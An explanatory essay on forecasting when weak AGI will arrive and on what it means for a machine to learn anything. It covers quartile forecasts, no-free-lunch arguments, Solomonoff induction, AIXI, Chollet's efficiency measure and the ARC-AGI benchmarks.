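# Timelines for weak artificial general intelligence: what it means to learn anything, and how to judge a forecast's range

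## What is a weak AGI, and what does a dated forecast of one say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do many kinds of task, unlike narrow AI, which does one thing, such as play chess or recognise speech. A weak AGI is an AI system general enough to learn or do a very wide variety of tasks, but it need not match humans at most of them. AI researchers, company heads and amateur forecasters have published many predictions, known in the field as timelines, of when some form of AGI will arrive. To compare two timelines, a reader has to know what each forecaster would count as AGI and how to read the probabilities attached to the dates.

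Ilya Sutskever, a prominent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the term "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI". A chess program could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else, so people began to ask for an AI that could do everything. That history explains why a chess program doesn't count as AGI, but it doesn't settle what would.

### Three things called AGI

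One hypothetical worker is slow, and clumsy for weeks at anything new, but with a patient teacher she can learn any trade, including plumbing, bookkeeping and violin repair. Another is better than almost anyone at ten trades but can't learn an eleventh. The expert would easily win an exam on those ten trades. But if both spent a year in a workshop that practises an unfamiliar trade, only the slow learner would be of any use by the end.

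The apprentice stands for a *general learner*, a system that is general because it can acquire new skills. The expert stands for a system that passes a fixed list of tests written in advance, however it acquired its skills. *Human-equivalent AI* is a higher bar than either worker meets, since it must match a typical or expert human across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers use "AGI" for all three, often without noticing that they have switched meanings. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) gives examples of writers who treat "AGI" and "human-level AI" as the same thing.

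The idea of a general learner is not new. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) quotes the AI researcher Nilsson, who wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Sutskever describes a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to start, and whom an employer sends off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel distinguished a mind that can learn every job from a finished mind that already knows every job, and Sutskever agreed that he meant the learner. He added that a human being is not an AGI by the finished-mind standard either, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning (keeping and building on what one learns in use). He calls his student a superintelligence because it learns very fast, but a system that learned the same jobs slowly would be just as general, since "can learn anything" doesn't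 specify a speed.

Each of these meanings has a weakness, as Kriuk (2026) discusses in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*. "Can learn any task" doesn't specify what counts as learning. A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, or engineers can adjust its stored weights with extra training or retrain it from the start. If all of these count, a system with broad enough training could pass for a learner while mostly drawing on what it already had. A list of abilities is never complete, and a collection of narrow skills is not obviously general intelligence. Human-equivalence needs a human to compare with, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) emphasizes that people differ in education, culture, age and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine the scores.

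Some definitions fit more than one category. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a fixed list of tests, drawn from a century of human intelligence testing, and aims for human equivalence by setting the bar at the level of a well-educated adult.

The same evidence can support different verdicts on whether a system is AGI, depending on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based only on task performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's graded scale of levels, the battery from human intelligence testing, and definitions that measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. There was too little evidence to judge it under definitions based on replacing human labour. One author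 chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are weak evidence about today's systems. But the definitions measure different things, and scoring newer systems would not change that.

People also use "weak" AGI to mean different things. The researcher Andy Matuschak described GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, as "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because, in his view, it did almost any short intellectual task at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. "Amnesiac" is a serious qualification, since a system that keeps nothing from one job to the next is poorly suited to learning on the job, however much it knows at the start. By Matuschak's usage, weak AGI arrived in 2023, but he notes that the forecasting site Metaculus, which hosts the best-known question on the arrival of "weakly general AI", sets stricter criteria.

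### Reading a date that comes with probabilities

A careful forecaster spreads 100% of probability over all the possible dates and "never", instead of naming a single day. The result is a probability distribution. Metaculus collects forecasts in this form on its date questions, where participants drag a slider to shape a curve over a range of dates.

A few numbers summarise the curve. Her *median date* is the date by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely. Her *quartiles* are the dates by which she thinks it is 25% and 75% likely, and the span between them is her 50% *range*. Her 90% range runs from her 5% date to her 95% date. People loosely call these ranges error bars.

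Take an invented forecast, dated the end of 2026. The forecaster gives weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031 and 75% by the end of 2038. In short form her numbers are 2028, 2031, 2038, and they commit her to this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 25% | 12.5 points |
| 2029–2031 | 25% | 8.3 points |
| 2032–2038 | 25% | 3.6 points |
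| After 2038, or never | 25% | depends on the share for "never" |

The lower quartile is three years before the median, and the upper quartile is seven years after it. Most timelines stretch further on the late side like this, partly because an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today but has no latest possible date. Also, to arrive in a late year, the event must have failed to arrive in every earlier year.

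Suppose that each year, weak AGI has a 13% chance of arriving if it hasn't already. The chance that it arrives within n years is then 1 − 0.87ⁿ. That comes to 24% after two years, 50% after five and 75% after ten, which puts the quartiles at about 2028 and 2036 with a median of 2031. A constant yearly chance is therefore enough to make the range longer after the median than before it. The invented forecaster's upper quartile is 2038, two years later, so she must expect the yearly chance to fall. If weak AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, she gives it a 50% chance of arriving in the next seven years, or roughly 9% a year.

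In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long written debate, Tsvi asks Abram why anyone would expect it to fall, using the same picture of an urn. Abram gives two reasons. AI progress currently depends on exponentially growing investment in computing, which he thinks cannot continue past 2030 unless something quite extreme happens. And if those years pass without a breakthrough, that is some evidence that the current methods are not enough. He is talking about a far more powerful system than a weak AGI, but the argument about the shape of the curve does not depend on how powerful the system is. A forecaster who thought today's methods irrelevant would have less reason to bend her curve at 2030.

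Quartiles do not show how much of the final 25%, in the last row of the table, means "never". Suppose 20 of those 25 points do. Some forecasters report their dates on the condition that the event happens at all. If this one did so, she would drop the 20 points and rescale the remaining 80. Her median would then fall where the original curve reaches 40%, in late 2030, and her upper quartile would move from 2038 to where the curve reaches 60%, in late 2034 (assuming the chance is spread evenly within each period). The dates would change even though her beliefs had not. Without that condition, a forecaster who puts more than 5% on "never" has no 95% date, so her 90% range has no end.

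Suppose a newspaper prints "expert predicts weak AGI in 2031". She gives about an 8% chance that it arrives in that year. Even if a reader generously takes the headline to mean 2030 to 2032, she gives those three years together only about 20%. A colleague whose quartiles are 2030 and 2032 would get the same headline, but his forecast has very different implications for planning. She gives a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, two years before he does. If weak AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, people will say she was wrong, although she gave that outcome even odds.

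The philosopher Toby Ord makes this complaint about real forecasts in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought. His example is the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's probability curve peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a listener who hears "4 years" will take it to mean three to five, and that a policymaker who grasped the whole curve would more likely sum it up as "you have no idea when". He admits that this summary undersells the curve. It does, because a 27% chance within two years is a strong claim that someone with no idea could not make, but the summary is still a better guide to action than a single year.

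Trust in a forecaster's percentages should depend on her *calibration*, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often such forecasts come true. If she is well calibrated, about a quarter of the things she calls 25% likely should happen.

### Unsure about the world, or unsure about the word

The invented forecaster so far has been unsure about the technology. Suppose a second forecaster has the same numbers but holds firm views about the technology and doesn't know what people will agree to call AGI. He thinks they are equally likely to settle on a fixed list of tests or to hold out for human-equivalent AI. He gives AI a 50% chance of passing the tests by the end of 2028 and is certain it will pass them by the end of 2031. He gives human-equivalent AI no chance of arriving before 2032 and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2038.

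Mixing the two in equal parts gives him a probability of 25% by the end of 2028 (half of 50%), 50% by the end of 2031 (half of 100% plus half of 0%), and 75% by the end of 2038 (half of 100% plus half of 50%). His lower quartile, median and upper quartile are therefore 2028, 2031 and 2038, the same as the first forecaster's. But a single sentence settling the definition would immediately move his median to 2028 or 2038, without any news from a laboratory. The first forecaster would learn nothing from that sentence if she had a definite system in mind all along.

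Real ranges contain both kinds of doubt, and the doubt about wording can be large. Aguilera Briones cites older survey results in which the experts' median was 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two medians are 69 years apart, although the events sound nearly the same to an outsider.

Even if a forecaster has chosen a definition of AGI, it may become less clear as the date approaches. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but as they climb they can't agree on when they entered it. He still finds the concept useful for planning, which seems right, but the same vagueness affects a forecast of the *year* AGI arrives.

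Not every disagreement about AGI comes from differing definitions. In the debate between Tsvi and Abram, Tsvi uses "AGI" to mean a system that can originate ideas for itself. Abram uses it for "the merely-quite-general AI of today" and keeps "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for something that does almost anything better than people can. Even after Abram translates the question into his own terms, they disagree about what is likely to happen. Tsvi puts the chance that the leading companies' current work produces the real thing by 2030 below 4%, while he attributes an estimate of 60% by 2030 to Abram.

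Forecasting sites define the event being forecast through *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide when a question counts as answered. Metaculus wants them clear enough that everyone knows, before and after the event, which outcomes count. It reserves the ruling for its own administrators and rejects most questions that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to settle. Rules like these probably favour lists of tests, because an examiner can finish checking a fixed list, whereas testing whether a system can learn anything would never end. The forecasts with the clearest criteria therefore tend to be about systems that pass a fixed list of tests. Someone who wants to know when a system that can learn anything will arrive has to judge how much passing the list reveals about the ability to learn.

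## What would it mean for a machine to be able to learn anything?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder reported both sides in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

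LeCun argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. His favourite example is chess, which people play badly compared with cheap machines because they lack the memory to search many lines of play. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that the architecture of a general system can, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he counts both human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory. A task is computable if some program for such a machine can carry it out.) He also used chess as evidence that human intelligence is general, since brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game and went on to develop science and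 build the 747.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will one day match humans in every domain. They disagree about how much "anything" has to cover, and whether it still counts as learning if the time and data required are absurd. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied both questions for decades, and their results go against each man's claim if it is read literally.

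### Why no learner is best at everything

LeCun supports his view with the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a companion result for search problems in 1997. According to the learning version, every learner has the same average score on cases it has not yet seen, if every possible rule it might face counts equally.

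The smallest interesting case is learning a rule that takes two bits and returns one. There are four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a rule can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. A learner sees the correct answers for 00, 01 and 10 and has to guess the answer for 11. One simple learner guesses whichever answer it has seen more often.

| Answers for 00, 01, 10 | The rule, if 11 gives 0 | The rule, if 11 gives 1 | Majority guess for 11 |
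|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1 only if both bits are 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 only for input 10 | copy the first bit | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 only for input 01 | copy the second bit | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 if the bits differ | 1 if either bit is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 only for input 00 | 1 if the bits match | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | reverse the second bit | 1 except for input 01 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | reverse the first bit | 1 except for input 10 | 1 |
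| 1, 1, 1 | 1 except for input 11 | always 1 | 1 |

Two rules fit each row, and the guess is right for one and wrong for the other, so the majority learner is right for 8 of the 16 rules. A learner that always guesses the rarer answer is right for the other 8. Tossing a coin or weighting the answers differently doesn't change the average. If a learner guesses 1 with a probability of 70%, it has a 70% chance of being right under one rule in the row and a 30% chance under the other, which averages to one half. Seeing three quarters of the rule therefore gives the learner no information about the last quarter.

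*Response to Blake Richards*, a forum post, quotes the researcher Blake Richards making the same case as LeCun. He argues that AGI in the full sense is impossible because no learning algorithm can outperform all others on all tasks. The premise is correct, but a general learner doesn't have to outperform anything. It could come second to some specialist at every task people care about and still be able to learn them all. The objection applies even less to a weak AGI, which need not even match humans. The theorem also counts every rule equally, including the vast majority that nobody will ever want to learn.

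### What an arbitrary rule costs

If every rule is equally likely, the answer for one input carries no information about the answer for any other. The only way to learn the rule is to see the answer for every input, and a rule on n bits has 2ⁿ inputs. That is about a million examples for n = 20, which is manageable, but about 1.27 × 10³⁰ for n = 100.

A hundred bits can encode only a black-and-white picture ten squares wide and ten high. Yet a learner that saw a billion labelled pictures every second would need about 40 trillion years to see all the possible ones, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Even 90% accuracy would require seeing 80% of the pictures and guessing on the rest. After a billion billion examples, the learner would be more accurate than random guessing by less than one part in a trillion.

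LeCun uses a count of this kind to argue that human intelligence is not general. In AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, an earlier interview, he treats the optic nerve as a million fibres that are each on or off, and asks how many yes-or-no rules one could define on such a signal. His answer is 2 to the power of one million, but that is the number of possible inputs. The number of rules is 2 raised to that number, so his mistake understates his case. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of those rules, and LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

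The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to computers as much as to people. Storing an arbitrary rule on 100 bits takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits of memory, one for the answer to each possible input, and no brain or computer has anything like that. By this standard, every machine anyone will ever build is ridiculously specialised too. If "general" excludes everything physical, it can't be used to tell a narrow system from a broad one, so the count is a reason to define the word differently but not much of a reason to give it up.

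LeCun's other example in that interview is more informative. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. The scrambled signal would contain the same information as before. LeCun is confident that the child would never see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and points that are close together in the world would now arrive far apart. He gives no data for this thought experiment, but its logic is easy to check in artificial neural networks. If every input connects to every unit in the first layer, and the initial connections are random, scrambling the pixels makes no difference on average to how well the network learns. A network with local connections, like the visual cortex, usually needs fewer examples to learn from ordinary pictures, because its wiring builds in the correct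 assumption that nearby points tend to belong to the same thing. Scrambling the pixels makes that assumption false, so the network learns less well.

The chess example is weaker because it compares how well people and machines play, while the dispute is about what they can learn. Magnus Carlsen was born knowing nothing about chess, a game that played no part in human evolution, and learned it well enough to beat every other person. A machine can beat him, which shows that there is a limit to how well humans can play chess, not that they can't learn it.

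### Running any program is not the same as learning it

Hassabis's claim is consistent with the arithmetic because he asks for "enough" time, memory and data, but it depends heavily on how much counts as enough. Given 2¹⁰⁰ examples and as many lines, a notebook used to write down and look up the answer to every input can also learn any rule on 100 bits, though nobody would call it intelligent.

Another problem with the appeal to Turing machines is that a machine can be universal in Turing's sense without being able to learn at all. A home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited memory, is universal because it could run any program a modern supercomputer can, but somebody still has to write the program. Learning means finding the program from examples or by trial and error. So even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, it follows only that the brain could carry out any computable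 task if it had the right instructions.

LeCun and his co-authors replied to Hassabis a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they confused universal intelligence, which they take to be acting intelligently in every computable environment, with Hassabis's general intelligence, which they take to be adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They maintain that humans can do neither. They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete, and argue that if it were, its finite memory, time and attention would still limit it to a small fraction of possible problems.

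The paper is right about that. It also argues that generality is a bad goal even for machines, because a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has nothing left for each. This would follow if a system had to practise every task in advance, but a learner only has to spend effort on the tasks that come up. The argument also treats tasks as unrelated, although the paper accepts that training on several tasks can help when they share some structure (and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity). Its example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. The paper finds it unlikely that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either. That may well be true, but a system can be able to learn any task without matching the best specialist at each one.

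Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can quickly adapt to any useful task. This is a general learner with a speed requirement, so much of the disagreement is about the word "general".

### Betting on simple worlds

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all rules are equally likely. If some are more likely than others, a learner that favors them can do better than chance. In the table of sixteen, six rules are simpler than the rest: always 0, always 1, copy the first bit, copy the second, reverse the first and reverse the second. Six of the eight rows contain exactly one of these. Suppose a learner picks the simple rule in those six rows and tosses a coin in the other two. If all sixteen rules are equally likely, it is right half the time, like every other learner. If only the six simple rules occur, it is always right, while the majority learner is right for two of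 the six. If simple rules occur 90% of the time and the other ten are equally likely the rest of the time, the simplicity learner is right 92% of the time.

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this bet into a general method, now called Solomonoff induction. He measured the simplicity of a pattern by the length of the computer programs that produce it. A simplified version for yes-or-no rules shows why the method works:

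1. Give every possible program a starting weight of 2^(−k), where k is its length in bits. If no program is the beginning of another one, the weights add up to at most 1.
2. For each new input, let the programs vote according to their weights, and guess the winning answer.
3. When the true answer arrives, throw out every program that got it wrong.

Each time the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the voting weight was on the wrong answer and is removed, so the total falls by at least half. The program for the true rule is never wrong, so it is never removed. If that program is k bits long, the total weight can never fall below 2^(−k), so the learner can make at most k mistakes, however long it runs.

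Suppose the rule is "answer 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd", the inputs are 100 bits long, and the shortest program for the rule takes 500 bits. The learner will make at most 500 mistakes across the 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, without knowing beforehand what kind of rule to expect. Solomonoff's own version gives a probability for the next symbol in a sequence instead of taking a vote. He proved a similar guarantee for it in 1978. If a k-bit program generates the true probabilities, the learner's expected squared errors add up to no more than about 0.35k, however long the sequence runs.

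Mathematics doesn't guarantee that the world is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor (the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) as the basis for a definition of intelligence. The objection is fair as far as proof goes, since the no-free-lunch theorem shows that past data alone can't justify a preference for simple rules. But every learner has to assume something, and assuming simplicity has a good record. For example, physicists can write the laws they use to predict planets and gases in a few lines.

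### A score for every possible agent

Solomonoff's learner only predicts. Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an agent that acts, which he named AIXI. The agent acts in an unknown environment and receives observations and rewards. It considers every program that could be producing what it has observed so far, giving shorter programs more weight. For each possible plan, it calculates the weighted average reward across those programs, then takes the first action of the best plan. It repeats this after each observation.

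Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same weighting to define a scale of intelligence. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) grew out of Hutter's work on AIXI. They began with a definition in words, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

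| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent, understood as a rule for choosing its next action from everything it has observed so far |
| μ | one environment, which returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions |
| E | the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1 |
| K(μ) | the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on some chosen computer, the *reference machine* |
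| 2^(−K(μ)) | the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of program |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, between 0 and 1 |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon) |

This is the universal intelligence that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it in effect chooses actions to maximise this sum. Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss the definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, but the formula is a scale that also covers agents with low scores.

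An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one in a billion. Any single environment as complicated as chess or bookkeeping therefore counts for almost nothing. An agent could be hopeless at both and lose almost none of its score, so the score would be of little use to an employer, even if someone could compute it.

Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence measure exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program for an environment. To find it, one must know which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". More computing can bring an estimate closer to the true value, but one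 can never be sure how close it is. They therefore built a practical test that samples short programs at random and scores simple agents on them. Hutter had already designed a cut-down AIXI that considers only programs of up to l bits, running for up to t steps each. It needs roughly t × 2^l steps to choose a single action. For programs of 100 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰, the same factor as before, but here it multiplies computing time instead of data.

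A deeper difficulty is that a program's length depends on the choice of reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. LeCun makes a related point in his conversation with Manyika, that under any measure of complexity, almost everything counts as random and only a tiny number of things count as simple. The choice of machine has a limited effect on prediction, because one can always write an interpreter that lets one machine run another's programs. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching machines adds at most c to the bound on the learner's mistakes.

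For agents there is no such limit. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly. On one kind of machine, the shortest programs describe worlds where an agent that departs from some fixed routine, such as doing nothing, never receives reward again. AIXI on that machine sticks to the routine, so it never finds out that departing from it would not have ended its rewards. A predictor would recover, because it sees the true answer whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, however stupid, some choice of reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. In practice people would choose an ordinary programming language and avoid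 these perverse cases, but they would be relying on their own sense of what is simple.

### Strong learners cannot be simple

Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) showed that no compact algorithm a computer can run comes close to Solomonoff's ideal. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of bits by repeatedly running the predictor on the sequence so far and adding the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every bit wrong, yet a program only slightly longer than the predictor can produce the sequence.

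No runnable learner can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis's claim is therefore false if he means that one fixed learner can learn anything computable. If he means that for each computable task, some setting of the architecture would perform it, the claim is true of the idealised machine, but it doesn't imply that the machine can learn those settings. He refers to what the architecture can learn, which could mean either.

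The sequence that defeats the predictor is contrived and will never come up in a job. Legg's more practical result is that a predictor able to master every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, so a very strong general learner can't be a one-page algorithm. Evolution could have supplied that complexity to brains, and training data could supply it to machines. Legg also showed that beyond a certain level of complexity, a given system of mathematics can't prove that a particular predictor is this powerful, so people will mostly have to test a strong learner to find out how broad it is.

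### Learnable at what price?

A workable claim that a machine can learn something has to include the resources it needs to do so. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant provided a standard way to state such a claim. It specifies a class of rules, an acceptable error rate and an acceptable risk of failure, along with how many examples and how much computing the learner needs to meet them. Valiant counted a class as learnable only if neither requirement grows unmanageably fast as the problems get bigger.

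For example, programs of up to 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ rules. A standard formula for the number of examples needed is (1/e) × (ln N + ln(1/d)), where N is the number of rules, e is the acceptable error rate and d is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. With e and d both set at 1%, the formula gives about 70,000. A learner that finds any program within the length limit that fits 70,000 random examples can be 99% sure that the program will be right on at least 99% of new cases from the same source. Raising the limit to 10,000 bits increases the number of examples about tenfold, which is still far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ and feasible to collect for many tasks.

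The difficulty is finding the program, which can take an enormous amount of computing even when a few examples are enough to identify it. Modern ciphers show this. A cipher is a short, public program with a secret key of, say, 128 bits. A few blocks of text and their encrypted versions normally contain enough information to determine the key. But for a good cipher, nobody knows a way to find the key that is much faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. So no one can learn the rule, even though it is computable and has a short description.

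LeCun tells Manyika an early version of this story. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program they called the General Problem Solver. If a problem could be stated as a search, with a way to check proposed solutions, their method could in principle solve it. LeCun says they did not realise that the search is usually intractable. One example is the travelling salesman's search for the shortest route through a set of cities, where the number of possible routes grows extremely fast as cities are added.

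"Able to learn anything" can therefore defensibly mean that a system can learn a wide class of tasks that have some structure to exploit, to a stated standard, from a number of examples and an amount of computing that someone could actually supply. This is narrower than Hassabis's phrase and much wider than LeCun's conclusion. The class excludes rules without structure, and rules like the cipher, whose structure takes too much computing to find. It seems to include human trades, since people of ordinary ability learn them within a few years. We need experiments to find out how much of the class a given machine can learn, and how many examples and how much computing it needs.

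How much instruction a task takes also depends on what the learner already knows. The rules of bookkeeping fit into a short manual for someone who can read, add and use a spreadsheet, but a manual for someone who can do none of these things would have to begin with the alphabet. In Solomonoff's terms, prior knowledge acts like a change of reference machine, after which many useful tasks have short programs. A system trained on most of what people have written would need only very short manuals for many human tasks, so its broad training could be mistaken for an ability to learn.

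## How can a general learner be told apart from a system that already knows a lot?

A test score doesn't show where the skill came from. Two students might get full marks in a statistics exam, one by working out the methods from examples printed on the paper and the other by practising on past papers for a year. For people the difference is small, because a year of study also requires an ability to learn. But an AI model may have trained on thousands of near-copies of the questions, and outsiders can rarely check whether it did.

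In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He explained that people overlook this because a person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could probably have learned other things instead. A chess program, however, may contain only what its programmers learned. Skill at chess, or at any other single task, therefore can't show that a machine is a general learner. To show that, the machine has to pick up many skills that neither it nor its developers prepared for.

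### Skill divided by what it cost

Chollet's alternative is to measure *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. He gives extra credit when the task differs a lot from the examples the system practised on. His formula compares everything with the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

| Quantity | Meaning |
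|---|---|
| Priors (P) | the fraction of that program that the system already contains before training |
| Experience (E) | the useful information, new to the system, that it receives in training, as a fraction of the program's length |
| Generalisation difficulty (G) | the fraction of the program still missing after combining the initial system with the simplest program that gets the training examples right |

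For a single task, the score is roughly skill × G / (P + E). Chollet averages this over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the ones people value. Only the repetitions a learner needs count as experience, so a lesson repeated a hundred times counts as a hundred repetitions for a slow learner that needs them all, but as ten for a fast learner that needs only ten.

Suppose the shortest program that keeps a set of books well enough is 1,000 bits long (a real one would be far longer). A novice system starts with 100 of those bits and gets 400 from training, so it has to supply the other 500 by generalising. An experienced system starts with 800, gets 100 from training and has to supply the last 100. Both end up equally skilled, but the novice scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, while the experienced system scores 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.11. A system that started with the whole program would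 score zero, however well it kept books. An employer might still prefer it, but its skill at bookkeeping would not show that it could learn an unrelated task such as violin repair.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system because, as with universal intelligence, that requires finding shortest programs, so in practice the definition is a guide to designing tests. Chollet didn't claim his was the only valid definition of intelligence, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to efficient learning. That doubt matters less here because the aim is to recognise a general learner, whatever else intelligence includes.

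A fair test has to let a system start with some priors, since the no-free-lunch theorem means that a system without any would do no better than chance. Chollet proposed using tasks that depend only on knowledge people seem to have from birth, which psychologists call *Core Knowledge*. It includes the assumptions that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, along with a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. Words, arrows and chess pieces are excluded because people learn about them later.

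### How the puzzles leaked

In 2019 Chollet published a set of such tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the test-taker has to apply the same change to a new grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

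Those scores are weaker evidence of learning than they would have been in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that its staff gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still used ARC's colour code, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, so it had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data.

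Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from training models for them if the questions resemble the public examples, as they did in both tests. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on millions of them. The Foundation believes that this happened with both tests, deliberately or not.

### ARC-AGI-3

The Foundation released its current test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

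Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less than it did with the older puzzles. The designers also compared the games with one another, and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, typically for seven or eight minutes, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two of its ten players solved each game, not that anyone solved them all.

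The score depends on how many actions an AI needs compared with people. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI's score is the ratio of that baseline to its own number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The scoring was stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Even under the revised rules, the best model at launch scored only 0.5%.

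A model could score 25% on ARC-AGI-3 by finishing every level of every game in twice as many actions as people need, or by matching people in a quarter of the games and completing no levels in the rest. The first model would be a slow general learner, and weak AGI doesn't require human speed. A low score is therefore poor evidence against weak AGI unless one also looks at how many levels the model completed.

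ARC-AGI-3 counts actions to measure experience in Chollet's sense, and it restricts its tasks to Core Knowledge to try to limit priors. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that computation does not affect the score, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The paper's subtitle attributes results on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning. If that is right, some models scored badly because they misread the grid, which has little to do with learning.

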